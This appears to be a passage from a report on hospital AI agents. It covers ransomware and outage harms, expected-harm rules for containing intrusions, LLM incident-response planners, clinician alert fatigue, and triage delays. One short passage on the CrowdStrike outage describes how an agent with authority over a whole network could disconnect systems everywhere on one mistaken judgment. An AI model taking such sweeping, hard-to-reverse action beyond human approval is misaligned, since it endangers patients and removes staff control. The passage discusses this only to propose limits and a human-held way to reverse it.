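In the published results, from Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, the in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, from a base of about 3.7%. That is 127 or 140 more deaths per 10,000 patients. Both estimates are statistically significant but imprecise, and the lower one is compatible with an increase of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post that reproduces the abstract, gives the relative increase as 34–38%. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

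The earlier draft by McGlave and colleagues had smaller estimates and found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients may therefore have been so ill that they would have died soon after leaving the hospital.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the same research of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the whole period, or about one a month. The paper's own review collected 316 kinds of harm, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The posts are unverified, but they include details that studies miss. One reported a four-hour delay in getting results from a troponin test, the blood test for heart damage that the woman with the aching jaw would need.

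### Neighboring hospitals

When a hospital loses its computer systems, ambulances take patients elsewhere. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a nearby hospital group in 2021.

| | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
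|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |
| Median time from arrival to stroke scan | 19 min | 18 min |

The departments kept stroke care on time even though the number of strokes doubled, but people with less obvious emergencies waited longer or gave up waiting. This was a before-and-after comparison of one event, but *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) also found that emergency visits in California fell at attacked hospitals and rose at others nearby.

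It is less clear whether patients at neighboring hospitals die as a result. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in the death rate. They estimated a rise of 0.03 percentage points at the nearest hospitals, but their data are also consistent with a rise of up to 0.9 points. In a study cited by Straw and colleagues, the share of patients who survived an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. The 4.5% could mean one survivor among 22 patients, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The two findings are compatible because cardiac arrests are too rare to change a hospital's overall death rate much.

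### The outage of July 2024

Security software can itself cause an outage. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once, and those that installed it crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware, so they could measure the effect. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including record systems, scans, fetal monitors and heart monitoring.

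Tully and colleagues measured connections, not injuries, and some hospitals may have kept working by other means. The researchers could not see systems that can't be reached from the internet, so they may also have missed failures in those systems.

Recovery was slow because staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand. Nobody had decided to disconnect those computers, but an agent with authority over a whole network could cause a similar failure by acting on one mistaken judgment everywhere at once. A hospital can reduce this risk by limiting how many machines its agent may isolate without a person's approval, and by keeping a way to reconnect them that does not depend on the agent.

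Most of the services were restored within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48 hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days, about as long as a hundred six-hour outages combined. A single needless disconnection is therefore usually much less harmful than a missed intrusion, but false alarms can be far more common than intrusions.

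### One alert on two servers

As with the ventilator decision earlier, the hospital should contain now if

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,K$$

where *p* is the probability that the intrusion is real, *B* is the harm that containment prevents if it is, and *K* is the harm of disconnecting the server. *B* has to be a net figure, because patients lose the server during a real intrusion too.

Suppose the alert about the unfamiliar program has a one in five chance of being real. Assume that an intruder who spreads from the server does 100 units of harm, and that disconnecting the server in time prevents all of it. Assume also that disconnecting a billing server does 2 units of harm, because bills go out late, and that disconnecting a server that supports infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, does 60 units, because nurses have to program every pump by hand and may make dosing errors.

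| | Billing server | Infusion pump server |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, *B* | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Real intrusion: 0.2 × *B* | 19.6 | 8 |
| False alarm: 0.8 × *K* | 1.6 | 48 |
| Better choice | Disconnect | Leave connected |

The evidence of an intrusion is the same for both servers, but the agent should disconnect the billing server whenever *p* exceeds 2%, and the pump server only when *p* exceeds 60%. These thresholds depend on the assumed harms. If an intruder on the pump server could also tamper with doses, and a real intrusion there did more than 300 units of harm, the agent should disconnect it even when *p* is 20%.

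The hospital could also investigate for ten minutes and disconnect the server only if the intrusion is real. This calculation assumes that the investigation always gets the right answer and that an intruder is equally likely to spread in any minute, taking 29 minutes on average. The chance of a spread within ten minutes is 1 − *e*^(−10/29), or 29%, so waiting adds an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.29 × 100 = 5.8 units on either server. It also avoids the expected harm of a needless disconnection, which is 1.6 units on the billing server and 48 on the pump server.

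| Expected harm | Billing server | Infusion pump server |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect now | **2.0** | 60.0 |
| Investigate for ten minutes, then disconnect if real | 6.2 | **17.8** |
| Do nothing | 20.0 | 20.0 |

On the billing server, any investigation longer than about 2.4 minutes does more harm than disconnecting immediately. A minute of thinking is worthwhile if it settles the question, because the delay does only 0.7 units of harm. But if the answer depends on whether a supplier scheduled an update, the agent has to ask someone.

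Waiting ten minutes may also be riskier than this calculation implies. If a few slow intrusions raise the 29-minute average, most intruders spread sooner than that. The agent may not detect the program until some time after the intruder got in.

### Steps that staff can undo

That table has no good option for the pump server. Investigating is only slightly better than doing nothing, because if the agent confirms an intrusion, it still disconnects the server, which does 60 units of harm. Graded containment adds smaller steps the agent can take while it investigates.

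| Step | Effect on care if the alarm is false | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict one account | One person loses access, perhaps while prescribing | Restore access, in minutes |
| Isolate a network segment | Every device in it loses contact with the rest of the hospital | Reconnect it and check that each device has resumed |
| Shut down a service | Everyone who uses it switches to paper | Restart it, then enter the paper records, over hours |

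Suppose the agent blocks all the pump server's connections except those to the pumps. If this does 1 unit of harm over ten minutes and cuts the chance of spread from 29% to 6%, the total expected harm falls from 17.8 to 14.2 units. Nurses can also use the ten minutes to write down each pump's settings. If that halves the harm of a later disconnection, the total falls further, to 8.2 units.

Each hospital has to adapt the order of the steps to its own systems. Restricting an account is normally the mildest step, but it could be the most harmful if a laboratory analyzer uses that account to send results to every ward. Security staff may not know about such dependencies. Straw and colleagues describe a French hospital that canceled operations after an attack because staff could not verify which equipment was sterile without digital tracking. They also report claims by staff that patients died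 when broken paging or door systems kept help from reaching them.

Clinical staff should therefore agree to the steps before an attack. For each system, the agreement should list what the agent may do by itself, what needs approval and from whom, how the ward will work in the meantime, and who can reverse the step. It also needs a fallback action if the approver doesn't answer. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) quotes a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. In a hospital, defenders have to persuade a ward to accept losing a system that an attacker could break without anyone's permission.

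### When to take each step

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, worked out when to take each of a fixed series of defensive steps. They treated this as an optimal-stopping problem, where the task is to decide when to stop observing and act, as in the earlier rule for when an agent should stop thinking. The defender "stops" several times, and each stop triggers a stronger step. In their test, the first step revoked users' digital certificates and recovered stolen accounts, the second blocked traffic from suspicious addresses, and the third blocked all traffic from outside.

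The defender can't see the intruder directly. Every 30 seconds it receives counts of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, and updates its probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose this probability starts at 1% and a burst of alerts is ten times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. One burst raises the probability to about 9%, and a second to about 50%. If the intruder is so quiet that the same counts are only 1.2 times as likely during an intrusion as at other times, two bursts raise the probability from 1% to only 1.4%.

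Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy sets a threshold for each step, and that the threshold never falls as the defender uses up its steps. The proof assumes that higher counts are consistently stronger evidence of an intrusion. The last step needs the most confidence because it cuts off legitimate users along with the intruder. This supports the ordering in graded containment, where weak evidence can justify restricting an account but not shutting down a service.

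To find the thresholds, the researchers built a working copy of a network with 31 components, recorded 21,000 half-minute periods, and used the data to run simulated attacks. Their learning method beat the existing ones they tried. In the recordings, the least skilled attacker produced clearly unusual counts, but the counts for the two more skilled attackers mostly overlapped with those for normal traffic. Watching the same counts for longer would reveal little about a skilled intruder, so a hospital would need a different kind of evidence.

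In the model, the defender earned 1 point for each period of normal service and lost up to 10 for each period of intrusion, whichever systems were involved. A hospital would need a separate value for each system, since an hour without billing does much less harm than an hour without infusion pumps. The defender also had to take the steps in a fixed order and could not undo them, so the model leaves out the main advantage of a reversible step.

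### Response plans from a language model

Those thresholds apply only to steps that someone has already listed. A language model can read the alerts and propose steps for an incident that nobody planned for. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 incidents paired with responses. The model is small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Their system first looks up current information on the threat. The model then proposes three actions, simulates three recoveries from each, and picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

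A recovery is complete when the defenders have contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the intruder, fixed the weakness and restored services. On 25 recorded incidents, the system's recoveries were up to 22% shorter than those of three much larger models, including OpenAI's o3, all of which are now old.

The researchers counted recovery in actions, not minutes, so the 22% doesn't show that the system would stop an intruder sooner. A plan with five actions scores better than one with six even if the planning takes longer. The count also treats unplugging a billing server and unplugging a pump server as one action each.

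Proposing several actions makes it more likely that at least one is useful. If a fifth of the model's proposals are useless, the chance that all three are is 0.2³, or 0.8%. With five proposals it falls to 0.03%, but each extra proposal takes time to generate and simulate. These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent, and a model that misreads an alert may repeat the mistake in every proposal. Even if one of the three actions is useful, the system will identify it only if its simulations are accurate enough.

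A bigger problem for a hospital is that the researchers define a hallucinated action as one that brings recovery no closer. Disconnecting the pump server helps contain the attack, so it might not count as hallucinated. Their guarantee therefore limits wasted steps but doesn't limit harm to patients.

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a later system that adds a pause when the model is unsure. The software checks whether the proposed actions are consistent with the system's constraints and with the model's own predictions. If consistency is low, it rejects the actions and gathers outside evidence, for instance by trying them in a digital twin, a working copy of the network. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2025) uses a similar twin to test defenses. The operator can provably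 control the risk of hallucination by adjusting the consistency threshold.

A stricter threshold means more tests, and an intruder can spread while they run. A hospital could set a strict threshold for the pump server and a loose one for billing, and apply a reversible restriction during the test. The digital twin, a copy of the network, may show that disconnecting a server cuts off 40 pumps, but the software can't assess the harm unless clinicians have recorded which drugs those pumps deliver and how long patients can safely go without them.

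## Asking a clinician to check

When an agent needs a nurse's approval to disconnect a pump server, or asks a doctor to confirm a triage level or a dose, the check depends on how quickly and how well the clinician answers. The patient waits while the clinician notices the request, reads it and decides. The clinician may decide wrongly, and checking takes attention away from other patients.

Suppose a share *e* of the agent's proposals are wrong, and a clinician who checks them corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. As before, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the loss per minute of delay. A check that takes *t* minutes is worth requesting if

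$$L\,[\,e\,r - (1-e)\,w\,] > c\,t + a$$

where *a* is the harm to other patients from the attention it uses. Say the agent is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the clinician corrects seven of those and spoils three of the other 90, so that errors fall from ten to six. With the earlier inputs for septic shock, that improvement justifies a wait of at most 6.7 minutes, even if attention costs nothing. For cardiac arrest, the limit is about seven seconds. On the surgical wards mentioned earlier, staff took a median of more than 100 minutes just to acknowledge an alert.

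### Four ways to ask

Hospitals are used to requests to check an order, because prescribing software has long warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses as they enter orders. The options differ in what happens if nobody responds.

| Form of request | What the clinician must do | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Notify without interrupting | Nothing | The order goes ahead |
| Interrupt | Close a window | The order waits for a click |
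| Require a reason | Choose or type a reason | The order waits for a reason |
| Block | Get approval or qualify for an exception | The patient goes without |

A notice that doesn't interrupt can work well if it appears before the clinician decides. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, describe a red highlight that appeared around the checkbox of anything already ordered during the visit. Unintended duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for imaging. Duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not clearly change. The study was a before-and-after comparison in one Boston emergency department.

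Quiet notices are also easier to ignore. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. All four studies of quiet notices found better prescribing, but none was a randomized trial. Interruptive alerts improved prescribing in eight of 12 randomized trials. Few of the 69 studies measured whether patients did better.

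Requiring clinicians to give a reason gets a little more of their attention. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke. Hospital clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert, and 7.1 seconds when they had to type a reply or pick one from a menu. Some of the extra attention wears off. A new alert about high blood pressure took clinic staff a median of 10 seconds in its first two months and 6 seconds after that.

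The reasons clinicians record for overriding alerts may mean little. Doctors in Alabama told Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) that clinicians often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default (*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 37.7% of overrides in two Saudi hospitals had no recorded reason.

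Blocking an order does little harm when the patient can do without it. Horng and colleagues cite a hospital that used alerts to block repeats of more than 1,200 tests unless the doctor phoned the laboratory. Doctors phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone.

### What override rates measure

The most quoted figure on alert fatigue is that doctors override 49–96% of drug safety alerts. It comes from a review of 17 papers, reprinted in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). Only nine contained override rates. The 96% is the rate for medium-severity drug interaction alerts in a 2003 study of primary care in Boston. The 49% appears to come from a study of allergy alerts at a Boston hospital, where the rate rose from about half to about three-quarters in five years.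 The range leaves out serious overdose warnings, which doctors in one English hospital overrode only 27% of the time. It therefore shows how much rates vary between alerts, not what rate is typical.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) later reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found a similar range of override rates, 46.2–96.2%. Their lowest figure seems to describe the same teaching hospital for which Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) reported 73.3%. The 73.3% rate covers only allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts, so the 46.2% rate probably includes other types. The rate was higher still at the Alabama hospital, where Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

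Doctors override warnings mainly because so many are irrelevant, minor or repeated. Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and 70% were for a drug that the patient had already received. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share among all alerts may be higher. Doctors also override warnings because they lack time, trust their own knowledge or have no good alternative drug. In a survey that van der Sijs cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction warnings without checking them.

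Doctors can also override warnings for reasons other than fatigue. Fatigue means that people pay less attention to equally good warnings as they receive more of them. But a doctor might read a warning and carry on because they know the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, and the record would look the same as if they had never read it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug, and much of that difference could be due to sound judgment.

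An override is also not proof of error. In the 2003 Boston study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 496 overrides of interaction alerts by the doctors who overrode most often and found that 68.2% were appropriate. Across the studies in Poly's review, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, so wide a range that both the alerts and the reviewers' standards must have differed.

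Harm soon after an override is uncommon. Van der Sijs cites three studies in which adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the studies judged whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. But Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event when an override is inappropriate. A hospital has to review a sample of overrides to find the inappropriate ones, because the override rate alone doesn't identify them.

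### Retiring alerts

A hospital that wants clinicians to read an agent's requests may first have to remove other interruptions. A few alerts often cause most of the problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

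The worst alert was a reminder to verify the medications a patient takes at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. It went off when a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the physician often couldn't act on it. Better timing would fix that. Four of the eight alerts that had been consistently disruptive existed to satisfy regulations, which makes them harder to remove.

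For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital about why alerts accumulate. Committees were reluctant to add new alerts but rarely changed or retired old ones. They worried that without an alert, someone would miss a problem and an inspector might then cite the hospital. Changing an alert could take months of meetings. One member of the information systems staff thought an alert was doing really well if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time.

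Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts on the grounds that the patient has had the drug before. The lower figure counts only patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. But a past dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, and the records would look the same if doctors were overriding every alert by habit. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether a hospital could safely switch off 24 frequently overridden drug interaction alerts for everyone, and found limited scope for it; an alert that is useless to a heart specialist may still help a surgeon.

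### The trial of a nearly hard stop

Taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes serious bleeding much more likely. Brian Strom led a randomized trial of an alert about this pair at Penn Medicine, a health system. According to Penn Medicine, he called the interaction one of the very few shown to matter. It was therefore a good candidate for a block.

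Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, mostly doctors in training, to one of two groups. Clinicians in the first group who ordered one drug for a patient on the other, or ordered both together, saw a message that the system could not process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways around it. The clinician could enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a type of pneumonia that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or could phone the pharmacist. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop. In the second group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the interaction, as was usual at the hospitals.

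The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with a recognized treatment delay | 4 | 0 |

The block had a far larger effect than the phone calls. But it delayed the antibiotic for two patients who needed it and warfarin for two others. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial began in August 2006 and was to run for seven months, but the ethics board ended it after six because of these four patients.

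The same board had initially objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the second group might be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the delays might have gone unnoticed.

Accounts differ on how much harm the delays did. Penn Medicine reported that they injured nobody, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

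The block produced about 85 more desired responses than expected at the usual-practice rate. It also caused four delays, roughly one for every 21 orders it changed. If fewer than one in 21 of those changes prevented harm as serious as the delay, the block did more harm than good. Four delays are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5% of alerts. The measure of success was also flawed, because it counted giving up on a drug the patient needed as a desired response.

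The trial shows that a forced pause can prevent one harm and cause another. An agent that holds an order until someone approves it carries the same risk, and a hospital will see the harm only if it follows up the patients whose orders never went through.

### Does slowing down improve diagnosis?

Experiments with doctors give surprisingly little support for the assumption behind asking a clinician to check, which is that people do better when they stop to think. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 written cases to 204 doctors in training. They told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds a case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The groups came from successive years and were not randomized,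 so existing differences between them could have hidden a small benefit from taking more care.

In both groups, doctors spent about 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. A long pause is therefore no sign of a good answer, though the extra thinking didn't necessarily cause the errors, since hard cases take longer.

A diagnostic time-out is a pause to ask what else the illness might be. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) tested a simple version in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*. In the study, 47 doctors in training diagnosed 16 cases and could then return to each one and change their answer. They revised 8% of their diagnoses, and the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2.

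In both experiments, the doctors had only the facts they started with. If a doctor doesn't know that a heart attack can cause jaw pain, another 20 seconds of thought won't help. A pause at the bedside may do more, because the doctor can use it to examine the patient or call a colleague. An agent that asks for a check should request a specific observation or piece of knowledge, not just tell the doctor to think again.

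### Approving by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) lists it among the ways record systems themselves contribute to medication errors. Automation bias and alert fatigue can both come from the habit of clicking whatever clears the screen, though they seem to be opposites. This habit favors the doctor's original order when the easiest click dismisses a warning, and the agent's proposal when the easiest click approves it.

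A hurried clinician may therefore approve a proposal without really checking it. At Duke, clinicians closed 67% of hospital alerts in under three seconds. That may be long enough to recognize a familiar reminder, but it is too short to compare a proposed dose with a patient's kidney function.

In the example at the start of this section, a careful clinician corrected seven of the agent's ten errors. Suppose a rushed clinician corrects only one and changes nothing else. With the septic shock inputs, the longest worthwhile wait falls from 6.7 minutes to 1.7. The patient may still wait ten minutes for the clinician to respond, and the record will list all 100 proposals as checked by a human.

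Asking clinicians to agree with a proposal also makes it easy for them to do so. They could record their own judgment before they see the agent's, although this takes longer. A hospital can test its checks by running drills in which some proposals contain a known error, with a safeguard to keep those proposals from reaching a patient. The share of these errors that clinicians catch is an estimate of *r*.

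### Clinician-minutes per real event

Real checks take much longer than three seconds. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) studied messages that primary care doctors could open when they chose. Doctors spent an average of 106 seconds on a message they followed up and 26 seconds on one they only read.

If a check takes *m* minutes, and clinicians recognize a share *q* of the real events they are asked about, the time spent per event found is

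$$\frac{m}{\text{PPV} \times q}$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value of the requests. The table compares two agents that each ask about ten real events a day, with 106 seconds per check. The first has a PPV of 7.3%, the share of relevant alerts in the drug study above.

| | PPV 7.3% | PPV 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 137 | 20 |
| Total checking time | 4 hours 2 minutes | 35 minutes |
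| Time per event found, if clinicians recognize all ten | 24 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Time per event found, if they recognize eight | 30 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

Twenty-four minutes may be worth spending to catch a fatal overdose, but not a duplicate blood test. But *q* probably won't stay the same at both values, because people who have found nothing in the last dozen checks tend to look less carefully at the next. If clinicians with 137 requests a day recognize only half the real events, the time rises to 48 minutes for each one found, and they miss the other five.

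More likely, they will stop doing full checks. The typical Duke clinician spent less than a minute a month on pop-ups, so Elias and colleagues doubt that lost time causes alert fatigue and point instead to interruptions, which break a clinician's concentration on other work. The calculation leaves out these interruptions, so it understates the burden of asking often. The burden is also uneven. The 5% of Duke clinicians who saw the most alerts received 41% of them, and an average across all staff would not show who is most likely to click without reading.

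### When to ask

Asking helps most when the person knows something that the agent doesn't. The nurse beside the woman with the aching jaw can see that she is gray and sweating, and a pharmacist may know why a patient needs an antibiotic despite the warfarin. A doctor who reads the same record as the agent has less to add. The agent should ask for the missing fact. A nurse can answer "Is she sweating?" in seconds, and it is hard to answer without looking at the patient. If the agent asks "Do you agree with level 3?" instead, the nurse may click yes without checking.

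The clinician also has to be able to answer in time. The first formula gives the longest worthwhile wait, which a hospital can compare with how long its staff take to respond overnight. If they usually take longer, the agent should take a safe first step and ask about the next one. In the warfarin trial, the software could have allowed an urgent first dose and required approval for the second, if a single dose was safe.

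Finally, requests have to be rare enough for clinicians to read them. If a ward can spare 30 minutes a day for checks of 106 seconds each, the agent can ask about 17 times. It should ask about the patients for whom an answer is most likely to change the decision. If it regularly needs more than 17 requests, the hospital should improve the agent or retire other alerts before raising the limit, because each added request leaves clinicians less attention for the rest.

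## Who bears the cost of the delay

While an agent spends a minute thinking about a woman with an aching jaw, she waits a minute longer for treatment. If the triage nurse has to wait too, so does everyone in line behind her. The hospital pays for the nurse's time and the computing, and a court may later order someone to pay compensation. Whoever chose the length of the pause may not have to wait or pay.

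| Party | Harm to health or work | Money | Legal liability | Say over the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient being assessed | Later treatment | Perhaps a longer stay | None | Almost none |
| Patients behind | Longer wait | Perhaps a longer stay | None | None |
| Clinicians | Interruptions and blame | Usually little | For their own negligence | Some, if the hospital asks them |
| Hospital | – | Staff, computing, extra care | For its staff and how it runs the system | Sets the limit and the fallback |
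| Software maker | – | Testing and compliance | For defects in the product | Sets the defaults |
| Insurer | – | Treatment or legal claims | To pay what its policy covers | Indirect, through payment rules |

"Insurer" covers both a health insurer, which pays for treatment, and a liability insurer, which pays claims against a doctor, hospital or company.

### Thirty seconds at the triage desk

Suppose an emergency department has one triage desk. Ten patients an hour arrive at random, and each takes five minutes on average. If service times are exponential, meaning many short assessments and a few long ones, the average wait for the desk is

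$$W = \frac{\rho\,S}{1-\rho}$$

where *S* is the average time at the desk and ρ is the share of time the desk is busy. This is the earlier formula for a busy processor, minus the patient's own time at the desk. Ten patients take up 50 minutes of each hour, so ρ is 5/6 and the average wait is 25 minutes.

If the agent thinks for 30 seconds per patient while the nurse and the patient wait, the average time at the desk rises to 5.5 minutes and the average wait to about 60 minutes. The desk had only ten spare minutes an hour to work through a backlog, and thinking uses five of them. A full minute per patient would use all ten, and the line would keep growing for as long as patients arrived at that rate.

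| Arrangement | Average time at the desk | Desk busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 5 min | 83% | 25 min |
| 30 seconds for every patient | 5.5 min | 92% | 60 min |
| 30 seconds for one patient in five | 5.1 min | 85% | 29 min |
| 30 seconds while the nurse takes vital signs | 5 min | 83% | 25 min |
| 30 seconds for every patient, two desks | 5.5 min | 46% | 1.5 min |

These are long-run averages, so a rush that lasts an hour or two would produce a shorter line. If the pause is always exactly 30 seconds, the average wait is 55 minutes instead of 60. With only five arrivals an hour, the pause would raise the wait from 3.6 minutes to 4.7, so a hospital can tolerate longer pauses at four in the morning than at six in the evening.

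In the busy department, each patient waits 30 seconds while the agent pauses over their own case and an extra 35 minutes because of its pauses for everyone else. The earlier rule for the longest worthwhile pause counted only the patient's own pause, and it gave a limit of 12 minutes with the septic shock inputs. If everyone in this line got worse at the septic shock rate and the agent paused for each of them, the limit would be about 15 seconds.

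Waiting for triage is especially dangerous because nobody has yet sorted the patients by urgency. Someone with symptoms of a heart attack may wait an hour behind people with sprained ankles before staff assess her and can move her ahead.

The agent can avoid the problem by thinking during other work that takes at least as long. While the nurse measures the patient's blood pressure, the agent can start with her complaint and medical record, then check whether the new readings change its answer. Opening a second desk helps even more, though it requires another nurse. The hospital can choose either remedy without needing a faster model.

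Better triage can also shorten waits. *A simple triage fix cuts emergency department wait times by 11 minutes* (Shryock, 2026) describes a protocol that achieved this without new beds or staff by changing where patients received care. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues studied shortened stays by about 16 minutes. A 30-second pause at one busy desk could cancel either reduction.

### Long waits and deaths

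Showing that waiting kills people is harder than the headlines suggest. The largest recent study in England is the Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025). It covers 6.7 million people who visited a major emergency department in 2021 or early 2022, but leaves out the most urgent 1.5% of patients and anyone who died in the department.

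| Total time in the department | Odds of death within 30 days of leaving, compared with two hours |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.1 |
| 6 hours | 1.6 |
| 9 hours | 1.9 |
| 12 hours | 2.1 |

The absolute risks are small. Among patients who spent two hours in the department, the adjusted death rate was 0.02% at age 20, 0.3% at age 60 and 0.8% at age 80. If the average ratio applies at age 60, a third hour is associated with about three more deaths per 10,000 patients. The statisticians adjusted for age, main complaint, past illnesses and many other factors, but they had no data on overcrowding. They say they cannot be certain that waiting caused the deaths.

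The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for emergency doctors, estimates in *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) that long waits were associated with 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025. The college calculated this by taking the 1,141,944 patients who waited 12 hours or more and needed a bed on a ward, and dividing by 72. It took that ratio from an observational study of more than five million patients, which found one extra death for every 72 who spent 8 to 12 hours in the emergency department. RCEM (2024) acknowledges that NHS England disputed its earlier estimates, which used the same ratio. The estimate is also weak evidence about the effects of thinking time, because these patients were mostly waiting for a bed rather than a decision.

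Other studies find weaker links or none. In *Emergency department crowding and mortality in 14 Swedish emergency departments*, patients who arrived at the most crowded times died at almost the same adjusted rate as those who arrived at quiet times (hazard ratio 1.01, interval 0.96 to 1.05). *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* (Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20 studies of boarding, the practice of keeping admitted patients in the emergency department until a bed is free. Hospital mortality was 21.8% in the studies with a 12-hour threshold, compared with 10.2% for patients who did not board. Leaving out one study cut the 21.8% to 3.9%, so the pooled figures cannot show when waiting becomes dangerous.

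The effect of delay is hard to measure partly because doctors see the sickest patients first, as in the sepsis studies. *Association between length of stay in the emergency department and short-term mortality* found that among the most urgent patients, those who stayed longest had 37% lower odds of dying within a week than those who left soonest. In the less urgent groups, longer stays were associated with more deaths. Short stays look dangerous for the most urgent patients because those who need an operating room at once leave quickly and often die anyway.

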